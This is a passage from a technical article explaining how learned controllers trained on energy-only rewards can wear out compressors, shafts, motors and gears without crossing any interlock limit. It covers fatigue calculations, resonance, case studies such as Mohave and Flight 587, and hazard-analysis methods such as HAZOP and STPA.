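# Mechanical wear and damage from learned controllers that safety interlocks do not catch

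## What is the problem?

A learned controller is a program that engineers train to run a machine. It can keep temperatures, pressures and speeds within their permitted ranges and still wear the machine out early, because it switches, reverses or shakes some part far more than anyone intended. The safety interlocks, which stop the machine in an emergency, do not act because the machine never crosses a limit that would trigger them.

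Suppose an office building is cooled by a chiller, a machine in which a motor-driven compressor takes heat out of water that is then pumped around the building. The old control program starts the compressor about eight times a day. To cut the electricity bill, the owner replaces it with a program produced by machine learning. In mild weather, the new program runs the compressor hard for a few minutes, then switches it off and lets the cold water already in the pipes cool the building. It repeats this six times an hour, or 144 times a day. The bill falls, the rooms stay between 21 and 24 °C, and no alarm sounds. In its fifth year the compressor seizes, long before the owner had budgeted for a new one.

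The building is invented, but real chillers would accept those commands. Trane's *Compressor Starts per Hour RTAC*, a manufacturer's support page for one line of air-cooled chillers, describes a timer that keeps each compressor's starts at least five minutes apart, which in practice allows at most ten or eleven starts an hour. Trane warns that one type of motor starter may suffer "excessive wear" at that rate. For another type, the starter's manufacturer recommends no more than four starts an hour because its resistors need time to cool. The timer would still allow six starts an hour, which is more than that recommendation.

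The energy saving is also plausible, but not guaranteed. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports on trained controllers at two real cooling plants. In its data, two running chillers drew more power than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW), but less power than one at 800 tons. A program that aims only at low energy use could therefore benefit from switching chillers on and off as the load changes. But every start wastes some energy while refrigerant and oil settle, as *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) points out. Frequent cycling therefore saves energy only if efficient running between starts more than makes up for that loss.

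### Control loops and setpoints

In a control loop, sensors measure the state of the machine, a controller computes commands from the measurements, and actuators carry out the commands. The sensors then measure how the machine responds, and the loop repeats. In the cooling plant, the actuators are the compressor motor, the pumps, the valves and some fans on the roof.

Controllers are usually arranged in layers. The upper layer rarely moves a valve directly. Instead, it sends a setpoint, a target value such as "chilled water at 7 °C", to a simpler loop below, which moves the valve. That lower loop is very often a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) describes PID controllers as the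 lowest level of control in the process industries.

Luo and colleagues' trained controller worked in the upper layer. Every five minutes it sent the plant twelve values, including a water temperature for each chiller (40 to 52 °F, about 4 to 11 °C), a flow for the condenser pumps, and the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as tuning the targets of a trusted controller instead of driving the plant directly. That description is fair for the temperatures and flows, but the number of chillers is closer to a direct command, because changing it from one to two starts a compressor.

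### Conventional and learned controllers

Engineers write the rules or equations of a conventional controller by hand. For a chiller plant, these rules are called the Sequence of Operations, and they tend to reflect long experience with the machinery. A Trane manual reproduced by ManualsOnline lists three timers for a plant with several chillers. One delays starting an additional chiller until the demand for it has lasted a while. Another gives the plant time to respond after a chiller has started. The third, a minimum-cycle timer, sets a fixed period between turning a chiller on and turning it off again, and the manual gives it the highest priority. In the invented building, the old program included a minimum-cycle timer, which was lost when the owner replaced the program.

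The behaviour of a learned controller comes out of training, either on recorded data or in a simulator. Much of the work on such controllers uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial: the program tries commands, receives a number called the reward after each, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into commands. For Luo and colleagues the readings were 50 measurements from the plant, and the reward r_t for each five-minute step t was the energy that the plant used in that step, with a minus sign. They state the goal as finding the policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

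r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later steps count for less. The controller must also respect constraints, which are limits that apply whatever the effect on its reward. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on the commands and 24 on the resulting measurements.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, most studies of reinforcement learning in buildings reward only comfort and energy cost, and rarely measure how often the trained policy switches the equipment. No term in such a reward depends on the compressor's age, and a start that saves energy raises the reward equally whether it is the first of the day or the hundredth. Their own reward, for a heat pump in a house, subtracts costs for discomfort, electricity and compressor wear. They price each start at €0.0133, by dividing a replacement cost of about €2,000 by a rated life of about 150,000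 starts, and add a surcharge for starts that are too close together.

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, so engineers prefer to run them in a simulator. Ahmed and colleagues trained each policy in a fast approximate model of the house, then tested it on a more detailed emulator. Each policy's training covered five million steps of 15 minutes, or more than 140 years of simulated heating. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, so they trained on the plants' own records, which grew by only about 300 data points a day.

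The heat-pump study comes close to the invented case. One training algorithm produced a policy that never switched the compressor off during the tests. Another, with the same reward and house model, produced a policy that started the compressor 4.29 times a day in the peak heating period, compared with 1.07 for the emulator's built-in controller, and 2.64 times a day in a typical period, compared with 1.50. The cycling policy also cost less to run, though largely because it left the house too cold. So a learned controller can cycle a compressor more than a conventional one does even when each start is penalized. The study is not evidence of damage, however. At 4.29 starts a day, a compressor rated for 150,000 starts would take about 96 years to reach that number. The invented chiller would reach it in under three years of mild weather if its compressor had the same rating.

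### Interlocks

All of this belongs to ordinary control, which keeps a machine within its normal operating limits. Separate equipment guards the safe operating limits, which lie further out. *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, distinguishes two kinds of protection. A trip detects that the machine has passed a set point related to a safe limit and brings it to a safe state. An interlock, in the narrow sense, blocks a control action that might start a hazard, whether an operator or the control system ordered it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary uses "interlock" for both kinds, since an interlock can be a protective response to an out-of-limit condition or a device that prevents equipment from operating while a hazard exists. The wider sense suits this subject better because neither kind acts in the cooling plant. A typical chiller has one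 interlock that stops the compressor when the refrigerant pressure gets too high and another that prevents a start unless water is flowing.

HSE asks that protective systems be sufficiently independent of the control system, so that a single fault does not disable both. This independence lets an owner replace the existing controller with a learned one and leave the interlocks as they were. Luo and colleagues relied on a similar separation. The building's management system ran its own safety checks on each command and could alter it before passing it on. Control returned automatically to the old program if the trained controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, and staff could also switch the trained controller off by hand.

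### Three conditions

Machines wear early for many reasons, most of them familiar to any maintenance department. The compressor in the invented building is an example of a narrower problem, in which the action is unwanted, no component has failed, and no protective function responds, all at the same time.

The damage is "unwanted" because the engineers would reject it if they saw it, even though nobody in the invented building ever said that 144 starts a day were too many. It is a side effect that the reward and the constraints leave out. There is good evidence that engineers do reject such damage when they think of it beforehand. Luo and colleagues required that chillers not turn on and off more than once every two hours. They used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run, partly because a trained model would have had to predict two hours ahead to respect that limit. *A Receding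 Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study of chillers at an Australian university, penalizes frequent switching in the reward. Still, some extra wear may be worth accepting. At €0.0133 a start, the 136 additional starts in the invented plant would cost about €1.80 a day, and an owner who saved €20 a day on electricity would be right to accept them. A large chiller's compressor costs far more than €2,000, so the real figures would differ. Someone has to compare the wear with the savings to know whether it is worth accepting, and nobody in the invented building made that comparison.

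The same condition separates this problem from a cyberattack. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, lists possible incidents that include unauthorized changes to commands or alarm thresholds that could damage equipment. It lists interference with equipment protection and with safety systems as separate items. An intruder who changed only the commands could wear out the compressor in the same way the learned controller does, without triggering the interlocks. But the intruder would intend the damage, whereas the learned controller is running as the owner installed it and nobody means to harm the compressor.

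When no component has failed, the sensors read correctly, the actuators carry out commands and the computer executes its program. The compressor does eventually fail, but while the harmful commands are being sent it is still sound, though wearing quickly. Trane's *Scroll Compressor Wear Calculation CGAM* gives a rough measure of this wear by adding the number of starts to the number of running hours. Trane uses it to share work evenly among compressors. If the invented compressor runs twelve hours a day under either program, its wear number grows by 20 a day under the old program and by 156 under the new one.

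The problem with the learned controller differs from a sensor fault because there is no faulty part for a technician to find and replace. If a thermometer in the plant stuck at 9 °C, the controller might well cycle the compressor needlessly, but a technician could fix the problem by finding and replacing the thermometer.

Whether the controller itself has failed depends on what its engineers specified. The 2003 edition of the international safety standard for process plants, since replaced, defines failure as the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function (IEC, 2003). A note adds that engineers may specify some functions by the behaviour to be avoided, and that this behaviour is a failure if it occurs. If the specification for the new program had included "no more than four starts an hour", the cycling would count as a failure. Specifications of this kind are hard to complete.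 Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation broke a constraint, but could hardly list all the constraints in advance, because they had never had to express them so rigorously.

The remaining condition, that no protective function responds, excludes cases in which an interlock should have acted and could not. One such case is the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005. Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* recounts that a tank being filled with petrol had a gauge for staff to monitor the level and an independent switch meant to close down operations automatically. The gauge stuck. The switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, but according to Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005*, nobody had fitted the padlock because the supplier had not explained what it was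 for. The tank passed its limit, which a working switch would have detected. In the cooling plant, by contrast, every interlock works and would pass a test.

Some machines have a function that could respond to cycling. A Carrier chiller manual, also on ManualsOnline, describes an alert that may appear after five or more "recycle" starts (restarts after a shutdown for low load) in less than four hours, and warns that so much recycling can shorten the machine's life. If the learned controller's starts counted as recycles, such a chiller could have raised the alert within the first hour, and the case would no longer meet the condition. But the alert is only a message, so the compressor would keep cycling until somebody acted on it.

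### The machines concerned

Cooling plants are a convenient example because compressor starts are easy to count, but the same problem can occur in any machine whose parts a trained program repeatedly moves or switches. On a wind turbine, the exposed parts include the drives that turn each blade about its own axis, as well as the blades and tower, which can suffer fatigue, the gradual build-up of damage from repeated loads that the material could survive individually. The exposed parts are valves, dampers and fuel feeders in a power plant, joint gears in a robot, and motors in a drone. In experimental fusion devices, which use magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas in place, the controller acts on the electrical supplies of the magnet coils.

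These machines receive commands at very different rates. In the two heating and cooling studies, the controller sent one command every five or fifteen minutes, so a harmful pattern takes months or years to cause damage, and a maintenance crew has some chance of noticing the starts in the log. A drone's controller may send hundreds of commands a second. If successive commands alternate between high and low, a motor can overheat within a single flight.

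## How can commands within every limit damage a machine?

An operating limit usually applies to one value at a time, such as a temperature, a pressure or a speed. Wear also depends on how often, how far and how quickly that value changes. Permitted commands often cause fatigue damage, but they can also set off vibration, overheat a motor or hammer gears.

### Fatigue

Fatigue damage depends on stress, the force per unit of area, which engineers usually give in megapascals (MPa). In high-cycle fatigue, the kind that matters most here, the metal springs back completely after each load, according to *Torsional Interaction Between Electrical Network Phenomena and Turbine-Generator Shafts* (2006), a report from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute. An inspector would see no change in the metal until a crack starts.

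To find out how long a material lasts, engineers load a test piece up and down over a constant range of stress, S, and count the number of cycles, N, until it fails. They repeat the test on fresh pieces at other ranges. For many metals the results lie close to this curve:

N = C / S^m

C and m are constants that depend on the part's material and shape. If m is 5, doubling the stress range divides the life by 2^5, or 32. EPRI gives a lower estimate for turbine shafts, saying that doubling the stress may use up fatigue life about ten times as fast.

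A test piece gets the same load every time, but the stress on a working part rises and falls by different amounts, so it is not obvious what should count as a cycle. The usual method is rainflow counting. A program reduces the stress record to its peaks and valleys, then finds a swing that is no larger than the swings just before and after it. It counts that swing as one complete cycle, deletes its peak and valley, and joins up the rest of the record. It repeats this until no such swing remains, then counts each remaining swing as a half cycle.

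Suppose the stress in a part goes from 0 to 80 MPa, back to 40, up to 100 and down to 0. The swings are 80, 40, 60 and 100 MPa. The swing of 40 lies between two larger ones, so the method counts it as one cycle of 40 MPa. Removing its turning points, 80 and 40, leaves 0, 100, 0, which makes two half cycles of 100 MPa, or one full cycle. The method treats the dip as a brief interruption in a single rise from 0 to 100, which is close to how the metal responds. Counting each of the four swings as half a cycle would miss that rise and, with m = 5, underestimate the damage by about 30%.

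Miner's rule adds up the damage. If a part would survive N_i cycles at a certain range and has gone through n_i of them, it has spent the fraction n_i / N_i of its life. The total damage is

D = Σ n_i / N_i

and the rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. For example, the utility Arizona Public Service, which counts stress cycles while its machines run, estimated that one short circuit on a line at its nuclear plant cost roughly 0.1% of a shaft's fatigue life, according to EPRI. That is a D of 0.001, so the shaft could take about a thousand such events if nothing else loaded it.

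### A shaft under two controllers

A hypothetical pump shaft survives 1,000,000 cycles at a stress range of 100 MPa, and m is 5, so C is 10^16. An interlock trips the machine if the stress reaches 200 MPa. The old controller adjusts the pump once a minute, and each adjustment takes the stress from 0 to 40 MPa and back. The learned controller that replaces it holds the flow closer to its target by adjusting the pump every 10 seconds and with more force, so each adjustment takes the stress from 0 to 80 MPa and back.

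| | Old controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Stress range | 40 MPa | 80 MPa |
| Time between cycles | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Cycles to failure | about 97.7 million | about 3.05 million |
| Life of the shaft | about 186 years | about 353 days |
| Share of life spent each day | 0.0015% | 0.28% |
| Highest stress, as a share of the trip level | 20% | 40% |

The learned controller damages the shaft 192 times as fast. Doubling the stress range multiplies the damage rate by 32, and the shorter time between cycles multiplies it by 6. The trip never acts because the stress stays below half the trip level of 200 MPa. Lowering the trip level to 100 MPa would not stop the shaft from failing within a year.

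Many steels have a fatigue limit, also called an endurance limit, below which they can in theory survive any number of cycles, but the example assumes that this shaft has none. If the limit were at a range of 60 MPa, the old controller would do no damage, and if it were at 90 MPa, neither controller would. The example also ignores mean stress, the level around which the stress swings. A higher mean often shortens a part's life, and the learned controller raises it from 20 to 40 MPa, so 353 days may be an overestimate. The result also depends on m. With m = 3, the learned controller would do damage 48 times as fast as the old one, instead of 192 times.

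Size and shape also affect the curve. *Biaxial/Torsional Fatigue of Turbine-Generator Rotor Steels* (1985) reports tests on specimens about 25 to 127 mm in diameter. Larger specimens required a lower life curve, and notched ones required a separate correction. An engineer who took m and C from a small, smooth test piece would therefore overestimate the life of a large, grooved shaft.

Miner's rule also ignores the order of the loads. EPRI points out that once an overload has started a crack, very small cycles can extend it. Something like this seems to have happened at the Dresden nuclear plant near Chicago. During a planned refuelling stop in 2004, engineers investigating a change in vibration found a crack about 13 inches (33 cm) long in a generator shaft, and later found a similar one in the neighbouring unit. The cracks appeared to have grown suddenly during a few large overloads and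 slowly in between, at fairly low stress. The experts did not agree on which disturbances had caused them.

To compare two controllers, engineers often reduce each load history to a single figure, the damage equivalent load (DEL). This is the constant load range that would do as much damage as the real, varying history if it were repeated a chosen number of times, N_eq:

DEL = ( Σ n_i S_i^m / N_eq )^(1/m)

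The constant C cancels out, so the calculation needs only m and the counted cycles. S can be a stress, a force or a bending moment. If N_eq corresponds to one cycle a minute for the invented shaft, the DEL is 40 MPa under the old controller and about 114 MPa under the learned one. The DEL is only 2.9 times as high under the learned controller, but damage grows with the fifth power of the DEL, so the damage is again 192 times as great.

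Even small increases in a DEL can therefore shorten a machine's life considerably. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025) reports that the turbulence behind a wind turbine raises the fatigue load on turbines downwind by 5 to 15%. If those figures are DELs and m is 5, the downwind turbines use up their fatigue life between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. Some researchers limit the DEL during training. *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated wind farm.

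### Resonance

The learned controller in the shaft example used more force than the old one, but damage can also occur without extra force. Every part has natural frequencies, at which it vibrates after a knock. Small pushes repeated at one of these frequencies build up a large vibration, as well-timed pushes make a child's swing go higher. The size of the vibration depends on damping, which is the loss of energy through effects such as friction. For a simple vibrating part with damping ratio ζ, a force at resonance causes about 1 / (2ζ) times the movement that the same force would cause if it acted slowly.

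With a damping ratio of 1%, the response at resonance is 50 times the response to a slow ripple of the same size in the commands. A ripple that caused a stress range of 2 MPa in the invented shaft when slow would cause 100 MPa at resonance. If the natural frequency were 20 cycles a second, the shaft would go through its million cycles in under 14 hours, again without reaching the trip level.

A controller can also amplify a vibration by reacting to it. If a speed sensor on a shaft picks up the shaft's own twisting, the controller treats the twisting as a change in speed and tries to correct it. A late correction may push the shaft in the direction it is already twisting, which makes the vibration grow. EPRI describes two Canadian cases in which conventional controllers did this. One in 1969 involved a power system stabilizer, a controller designed to reduce slow swings in a generator's output,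 and one in 1985 involved a governor, which regulates a turbine. The solution was to filter the shaft's natural frequencies out of the speed signal.

Neither case appears in EPRI's list of damaged machines. The list does include a generator at the Comanche plant in Colorado, whose shaft cracked in 1987. Investigators suspected that the unit's stabilizer and equipment regulating the voltage for a nearby arc furnace had together caused a damaging vibration. The case is similar to damage from a learned controller because ordinary control equipment may have cracked the shaft, but the cause was not confirmed.

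A small change can bring a part into resonance. In late 2002 a nuclear plant in Texas installed a spare generator rotor that differed slightly from the original. The change moved one of the shaft's natural frequencies closer to 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the American grid, and a turbine blade broke after a few days of operation. A part vibrating at 120 Hz goes through more than ten million cycles a day.

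### The Mohave shaft failures

The best-known failures of this kind happened at the Mohave power station in southern Nevada. A generator shaft failed there in 1970 and again in 1971, before anyone had found the cause of the first failure. An interaction between the generator and the electrical network caused both failures.

A long power line has inductive reactance, an opposition to alternating current that limits how much power it can carry. Power companies install series capacitors to cancel part of it. But the capacitors also give the circuit an electrical natural frequency:

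f_n = f_0 √(X_C / X_L)

Here f_0 is the grid frequency (60 Hz in the United States), X_C is the reactance of the capacitors, and X_L is the inductive reactance of the whole circuit, including the generator. Since X_C is smaller than X_L, f_n is below 60 Hz, which is why engineers call the phenomenon subsynchronous resonance.

If the generator's shaft starts to twist back and forth at a frequency f_m, the generator produces small additional currents at f_0 − f_m and f_0 + f_m, where f_0 is its normal electrical frequency. If f_0 − f_m equals the circuit's resonant frequency f_n, the lower-frequency current becomes large because the circuit barely opposes it. This current exerts a force on the generator that rises and falls at f_m, in time with the twisting, which makes the twisting grow.

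Ordinary equipment can produce this match. EPRI lists 32.3 Hz as one of the natural frequencies of a large turbine and generator at the Navajo plant in Arizona. Capacitors with about 21% of the circuit's inductive reactance would produce an electrical frequency of 27.7 Hz, which is 32.3 Hz below the grid's 60 Hz. NERC's *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011), a notice from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, puts the resonances of such lines between 10 and 50 Hz. Generator shafts generally have natural frequencies in the same range.

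After the failures, Walker, Bowler and colleagues (1975) ran resonance tests on Mohave's Unit 2. They made the shaft vibrate, compared its natural frequencies with the calculated ones, and measured the damping at several loads. Damping determines whether a small disturbance dies away or grows until the shaft breaks.

The shaft twisted beyond the strength limit of the steel under the collector ring (a sliding contact that carries current to the rotor). EPRI attributes both incidents to the resonance and mentions no faulty component. The capacitors were normal for their time, since power companies had already cancelled up to 70% of the reactance of some long lines. The case is good evidence that ordinary electrical conditions can break a shaft, but it does not establish that no protective function operated, because EPRI's entry on Mohave does not record what the plant's alarms and trips did.

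### Heat, gears and fast valves

Starting a machine stresses it through heat as well as force. The surface of a thick steel part warms up before the inside does, and the cooler metal keeps the surface from expanding. Steel that cannot expand in one direction develops about 2.4 MPa of stress for each degree Celsius, so a difference of 50 °C causes about 120 MPa. The stress fades as the temperature evens out, and cooling then stresses the surface in the opposite direction. A machine that runs hot for a week goes through this cycle once, while one that starts 144 times a day may go through 144 smaller cycles each day without any temperature leaving its permitted range.

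Frequent starts can also overheat an electric motor. The heat produced in its windings grows with the square of the current, and a motor connected directly to the supply may draw about six times its normal current until it gets up to speed. During those seconds, the windings produce heat about 36 times as fast as usual. They need time to cool before the next start, as do the starter resistors on Trane's chillers.

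Rapid reversals can overheat a motor even when it hardly moves. If a controller keeps switching the current between +10 and −10 amperes, the average current is zero and the motor may only tremble. The windings still get as hot as they would at a steady 10 amperes, because heating depends on the square of the current, which is the same in both directions. A motor that can take 10 amperes for a few seconds may burn out if the switching continues for several minutes.

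Reversals also wear gears. Gears need a small gap between their teeth, called backlash, to turn freely. When the motor changes direction, its gear crosses this gap under almost no load, picks up speed and strikes the teeth on the other side. The energy of the impact grows with the square of the speed. A controller that makes many abrupt corrections around a target can therefore wear the gears far more than one that moves slowly to the same position, even if both stay within the motor's torque limit.

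With a valve, the speed of closing matters. Water moving through a long pipe has to stop when the valve shuts, and the pressure behind the valve rises. If the valve closes before a pressure wave can travel to the far end of the pipe and back, the rise is given by the Joukowsky equation:

Δp = ρ c Δv

In this equation, ρ is the density of the water, c is the speed of the pressure wave and Δv is the speed the water loses. For water at 1,000 kg/m³, a wave speed of 1,200 m/s and a flow of 1 m/s, the pressure jumps by 1.2 MPa, about 12 times atmospheric pressure. In a pipe 300 metres long, the wave returns after half a second, so a valve that took ten seconds to close would cause a much smaller rise. Whether the valve closes quickly or slowly, the command is "close", and closed is a permitted position.

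### Flight 587

A badly timed series of commands can also break a sound part in seconds. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its fin, the upright tail surface that carries the rudder, shortly after taking off from New York. The plane crashed, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) found that the co-pilot had overloaded the fin with "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". He was flying by hand, and the autopilot was off for the whole flight.

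The aircraft had just met the turbulent wake of an airliner ahead. In about six and a half seconds, the co-pilot moved the pedals right, left, right, left and right again. The NTSB reconstructed the aircraft's rudder angle and its sideslip, the sideways angle between its nose and its direction through the air. Early in the sequence, the rudder was 11° to the left and the sideslip was about 4°. Less than four seconds later, the rudder was again about 10° to the left, but the sideslip had grown to 7°. When the first of the fin's main attachments broke, the rudder was between 10° and 11° to the right and the sideslip was between 11° and 12°. Although the rudder's deflection hardly grew, the sideslip nearly tripled because the co-pilot reversed the pedals while the aircraft was still swinging, and this increased the load on the fin.

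The load exceeded the fin's ultimate design load, which is the largest load that designers expect in service multiplied by a safety factor, normally 1.5. The aircraft's speed was normal. The limit below 10,000 feet is 250 knots, and the NTSB put the aircraft at 240 knots during the reversals and about 251 when the fin came off. It was also below its design manoeuvring speed, up to which an aircraft must withstand a full movement of one control. But the certification rules of the time required the fin to survive one full rudder movement and a return to neutral, not a series of full reversals.

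The NTSB named the design of the rudder system and parts of the airline's training as contributing factors. According to AIN's aviation news article *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007), the investigators wanted pilots to learn that they never need alternating full rudder movements to control an airliner. The aircraft had a device that reduced the rudder's travel as speed increased, but nothing limited how many times the pilot could reverse the rudder.

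## Why do interlocks not stop it?

People design interlocks for industrial machines much as they designed the rudder limiter on Flight 587. They imagine a dangerous event, then build something to guard against it.

### From hazard study to interlock

Before a plant goes into service, a team of engineers and operators carries out a hazard study. In one common method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the team goes through the plant section by section and combines words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each combination, they ask what could cause it, what would follow, and what would prevent any harm.

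In the invented cooling plant, "more pressure" leads them to a stopped condenser pump. The heat would have nowhere to go, and the refrigerant circuit might burst. "No flow" leads them to chilled water freezing in its tubes. For each event, they then choose a condition that an instrument can measure, a threshold and a response:

| Dangerous event | Measured condition | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
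| Refrigerant circuit bursts | Refrigerant pressure | 12.5 bar | Stop the compressor |
| Water freezes while the compressor runs | Chilled-water temperature | 3 °C | Stop the compressor |
| Compressor starts without water flow | Chilled-water flow | No flow | Block the start |

Suppose the circuit can withstand 14 bar, and the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a second once the pump stops. If the instrument may be wrong by 0.3 bar and the compressor takes three seconds to stop, the trip must act at or below

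14 − 0.3 − (0.2 × 3) = 13.1 bar

Normal operating pressure stays under 10 bar, so a threshold of 12.5 bar leaves some room on both sides. A much lower threshold would shut the plant down on hot afternoons, and staff who face repeated false trips tend to look for ways around them.

This interlock responds to the pressure itself, so it works whether a pump has failed, an operator has closed the wrong valve or a learned controller has sent a bad command.

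### How the wear gets through

"Compressor starts too often" is not in the table. The team could have found it by combining "more" with "starts", but they would probably have ruled it out because the old program had a minimum-cycle timer. Nobody reopened the study when the owner replaced the program.

An event that the team leaves out gets no interlock. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines a safety function as one that keeps equipment in a safe state, or brings it to one, "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, quotes this definition.

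If the team had listed the wear, they would have needed a way to measure it. A chiller's instruments measure water, refrigerant and electricity, not how much metal a bearing has lost. To measure how much a pump shaft twists, engineers have to attach strain gauges to the rotating shaft or compare its angle at both ends, which is easier to justify for a nuclear plant's generator than for a pump.

A threshold causes a further difficulty. A simple trip acts at time t if

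x(t) > L

where x is the measured value and L the limit. Fatigue damage depends on every load cycle since the part was new. In the pump example, the stress peaked at 80 MPa in the first cycle and at 80 MPa in the three-millionth, just before the shaft broke. No value of L separates the two. Many trips also wait a few seconds before acting, so that a brief spike does not stop the plant. If the delay is ten seconds, a value that crosses the limit for eight seconds and then drops back resets the timer each time.

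Interlocks that block commands have no memory either, unless someone adds a timer or a counter. In the invented building, water is always flowing when the chiller checks for it before a start, so the check never blocks one. No interlock in the table blocks a stop, because stopping is the safe response to every event listed there. But each stop leads to another start, so a trip would add another cycle to a compressor that wears out by cycling.

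Interlocks miss this damage largely because preventing it is not usually their purpose. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, functional safety deals mainly with harm to people and the environment, and with damage to equipment only "in some cases". The definition of harm in IEC 61508 does include damage to property, so a company may design a safety function to protect a compressor. But hazard teams rank events by severity, and companies usually treat a machine that lasts five years instead of twenty as a maintenance expense. This is often sensible, since few owners would want an interlock to shut off a building's cooling at noon to spare the compressor one start.

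### Separating control from protection

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which protects it. Both standards call for the kind of independence between these systems that HSE asks for.

Independence allows a simple calculation. If a controller lets the pressure reach the trip level once in ten years, and the trip fails on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs it, the circuit bursts about once in

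10 / 0.01 = 1,000 years

The weak point is the assumed rate of one dangerous controller failure in ten years. Under both standards, a company may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, for a controller it has not built to the safety standard. Analysts often use one in ten years. They also have to consider how the controller might fail, and typically assume that an output sticks at its highest or lowest value, or freezes.

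A failure rate probably describes a learned controller less well than it describes hardware, which fails at more or less random times. A trained policy that cycles the compressor in mild weather will do so every time the weather is mild, in every building where the owner installs it. IEC 61508 calls such a failure systematic, meaning that it has a definite cause and that only a change to the design or the way of working will remove it. Operating experience is also harder to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a controller has no more than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, engineers would need about 300,000 hours (34 years) of operation without one. Makers of conventional controllers can add up the hours of thousands of identical units, but if engineers retrain a policy every few months, much of its record belongs to earlier versions.

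Interlocks are designed to catch failures such as a stuck or frozen valve, and a valve that opens and closes every ten seconds is neither. Bad tuning can cause the same behavior in a conventional controller, where operators call it hunting. An engineer can usually stop hunting by changing one or two parameters, but a trained policy may have thousands, none of which sets the switching rate.

If the learned controller lets the pressure reach the trip level once a year instead of once every ten years, the circuit bursts about once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000. TR 5469 accounts for this by assigning AI that performs no safety function to Usage Level C if it can still affect one indirectly, for example by changing how often the plant needs its protection, and to Level D if engineers have segregated it well enough to have no effect. The cycling controller in the invented building would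 probably seem to qualify for Level D. It never pushes the pressure towards the trip level, so the calculation gives an excellent result even though the controller is wearing out the compressor.

The hazard study can also underestimate how often wear causes a failure. The team may list "pump shaft breaks" and take its frequency from records of similar pumps, nearly all of which ran under conventional controllers. The learned controller in the earlier example would break the pump's shaft within a year, so a frequency from those records would be far too low, as would any estimate of injuries based on it.

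### Looking for harm when nothing has failed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as a problem of control and does not start from a failed part. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STPA to AI systems in general. They argue that hierarchical control systems containing AI can be dangerous "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended". Many traditional methods may find nothing wrong in that situation.

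An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. In the cooling plant, the loss is the compressor failing years before its planned replacement, and the hazard is the compressor wearing faster than the owner budgeted for.

Next, the team draws the control structure. The learned controller sends commands to the building's management system, which passes them to the chiller, and measurements of temperature, flow and power go back to the controller. The drawing may show that the number of starts is not sent back, in which case the controller cannot take it into account.

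The team then looks for unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or ends it too soon or too late. Two actions stand out in the invented plant:

- The controller starts the compressor less than 15 minutes after its previous start.
- The controller stops the compressor a few minutes after starting it, while the building still needs cooling.

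The 15 minutes come from one starter manufacturer's recommended limit of four starts an hour for Trane's chillers. The early stop is the more useful finding because a conventional study would treat any stop as safe.

Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe action. Here the reward counts only energy, and the minimum-cycle timer was lost with the old program. The team also rewrites each unsafe action as a requirement that forbids it, such as "the controller must not start the compressor within 15 minutes of its previous start".

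The team finds the cycling with STPA because it named early wear as a loss. A team that named only injuries would probably miss it, as the hazard study did. STPA also suits commands that people can describe one at a time. For a robot joint that receives 500 commands a second, the unsafe action would be something like "commands a ripple in torque close to a natural frequency", and people are unlikely to write that down unless they already suspect resonance.

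ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, approaches the same kind of problem differently. It covers hazards caused by a function's inadequate specification or performance rather than by a broken part, a field it calls "safety of the intended functionality". A typical case is an emergency braking system that mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such a weakness. They classify driving scenarios as hazardous or not and as known or unknown, then try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous ones.

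In the cooling plant, the triggering condition is mild weather and the weakness is a specification without a limit on starts. The search for unknown scenarios is valuable because nobody in the building had thought of this one. But the standard covers only road vehicles and injury to people, so an engineer could borrow its method for a chiller but would not be required to. Even in a car, the standard would not cover a learned controller that wore out the gearbox early unless the worn gearbox endangered somebody.

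### What existing machine protection catches

Maintenance engineers may object that this account understates how well machines are protected. Many large machines have vibration trips, thermal protection for motors, limits on starts and many alarms. Some of these devices take past operation into account, and together they catch a good part of the problem.

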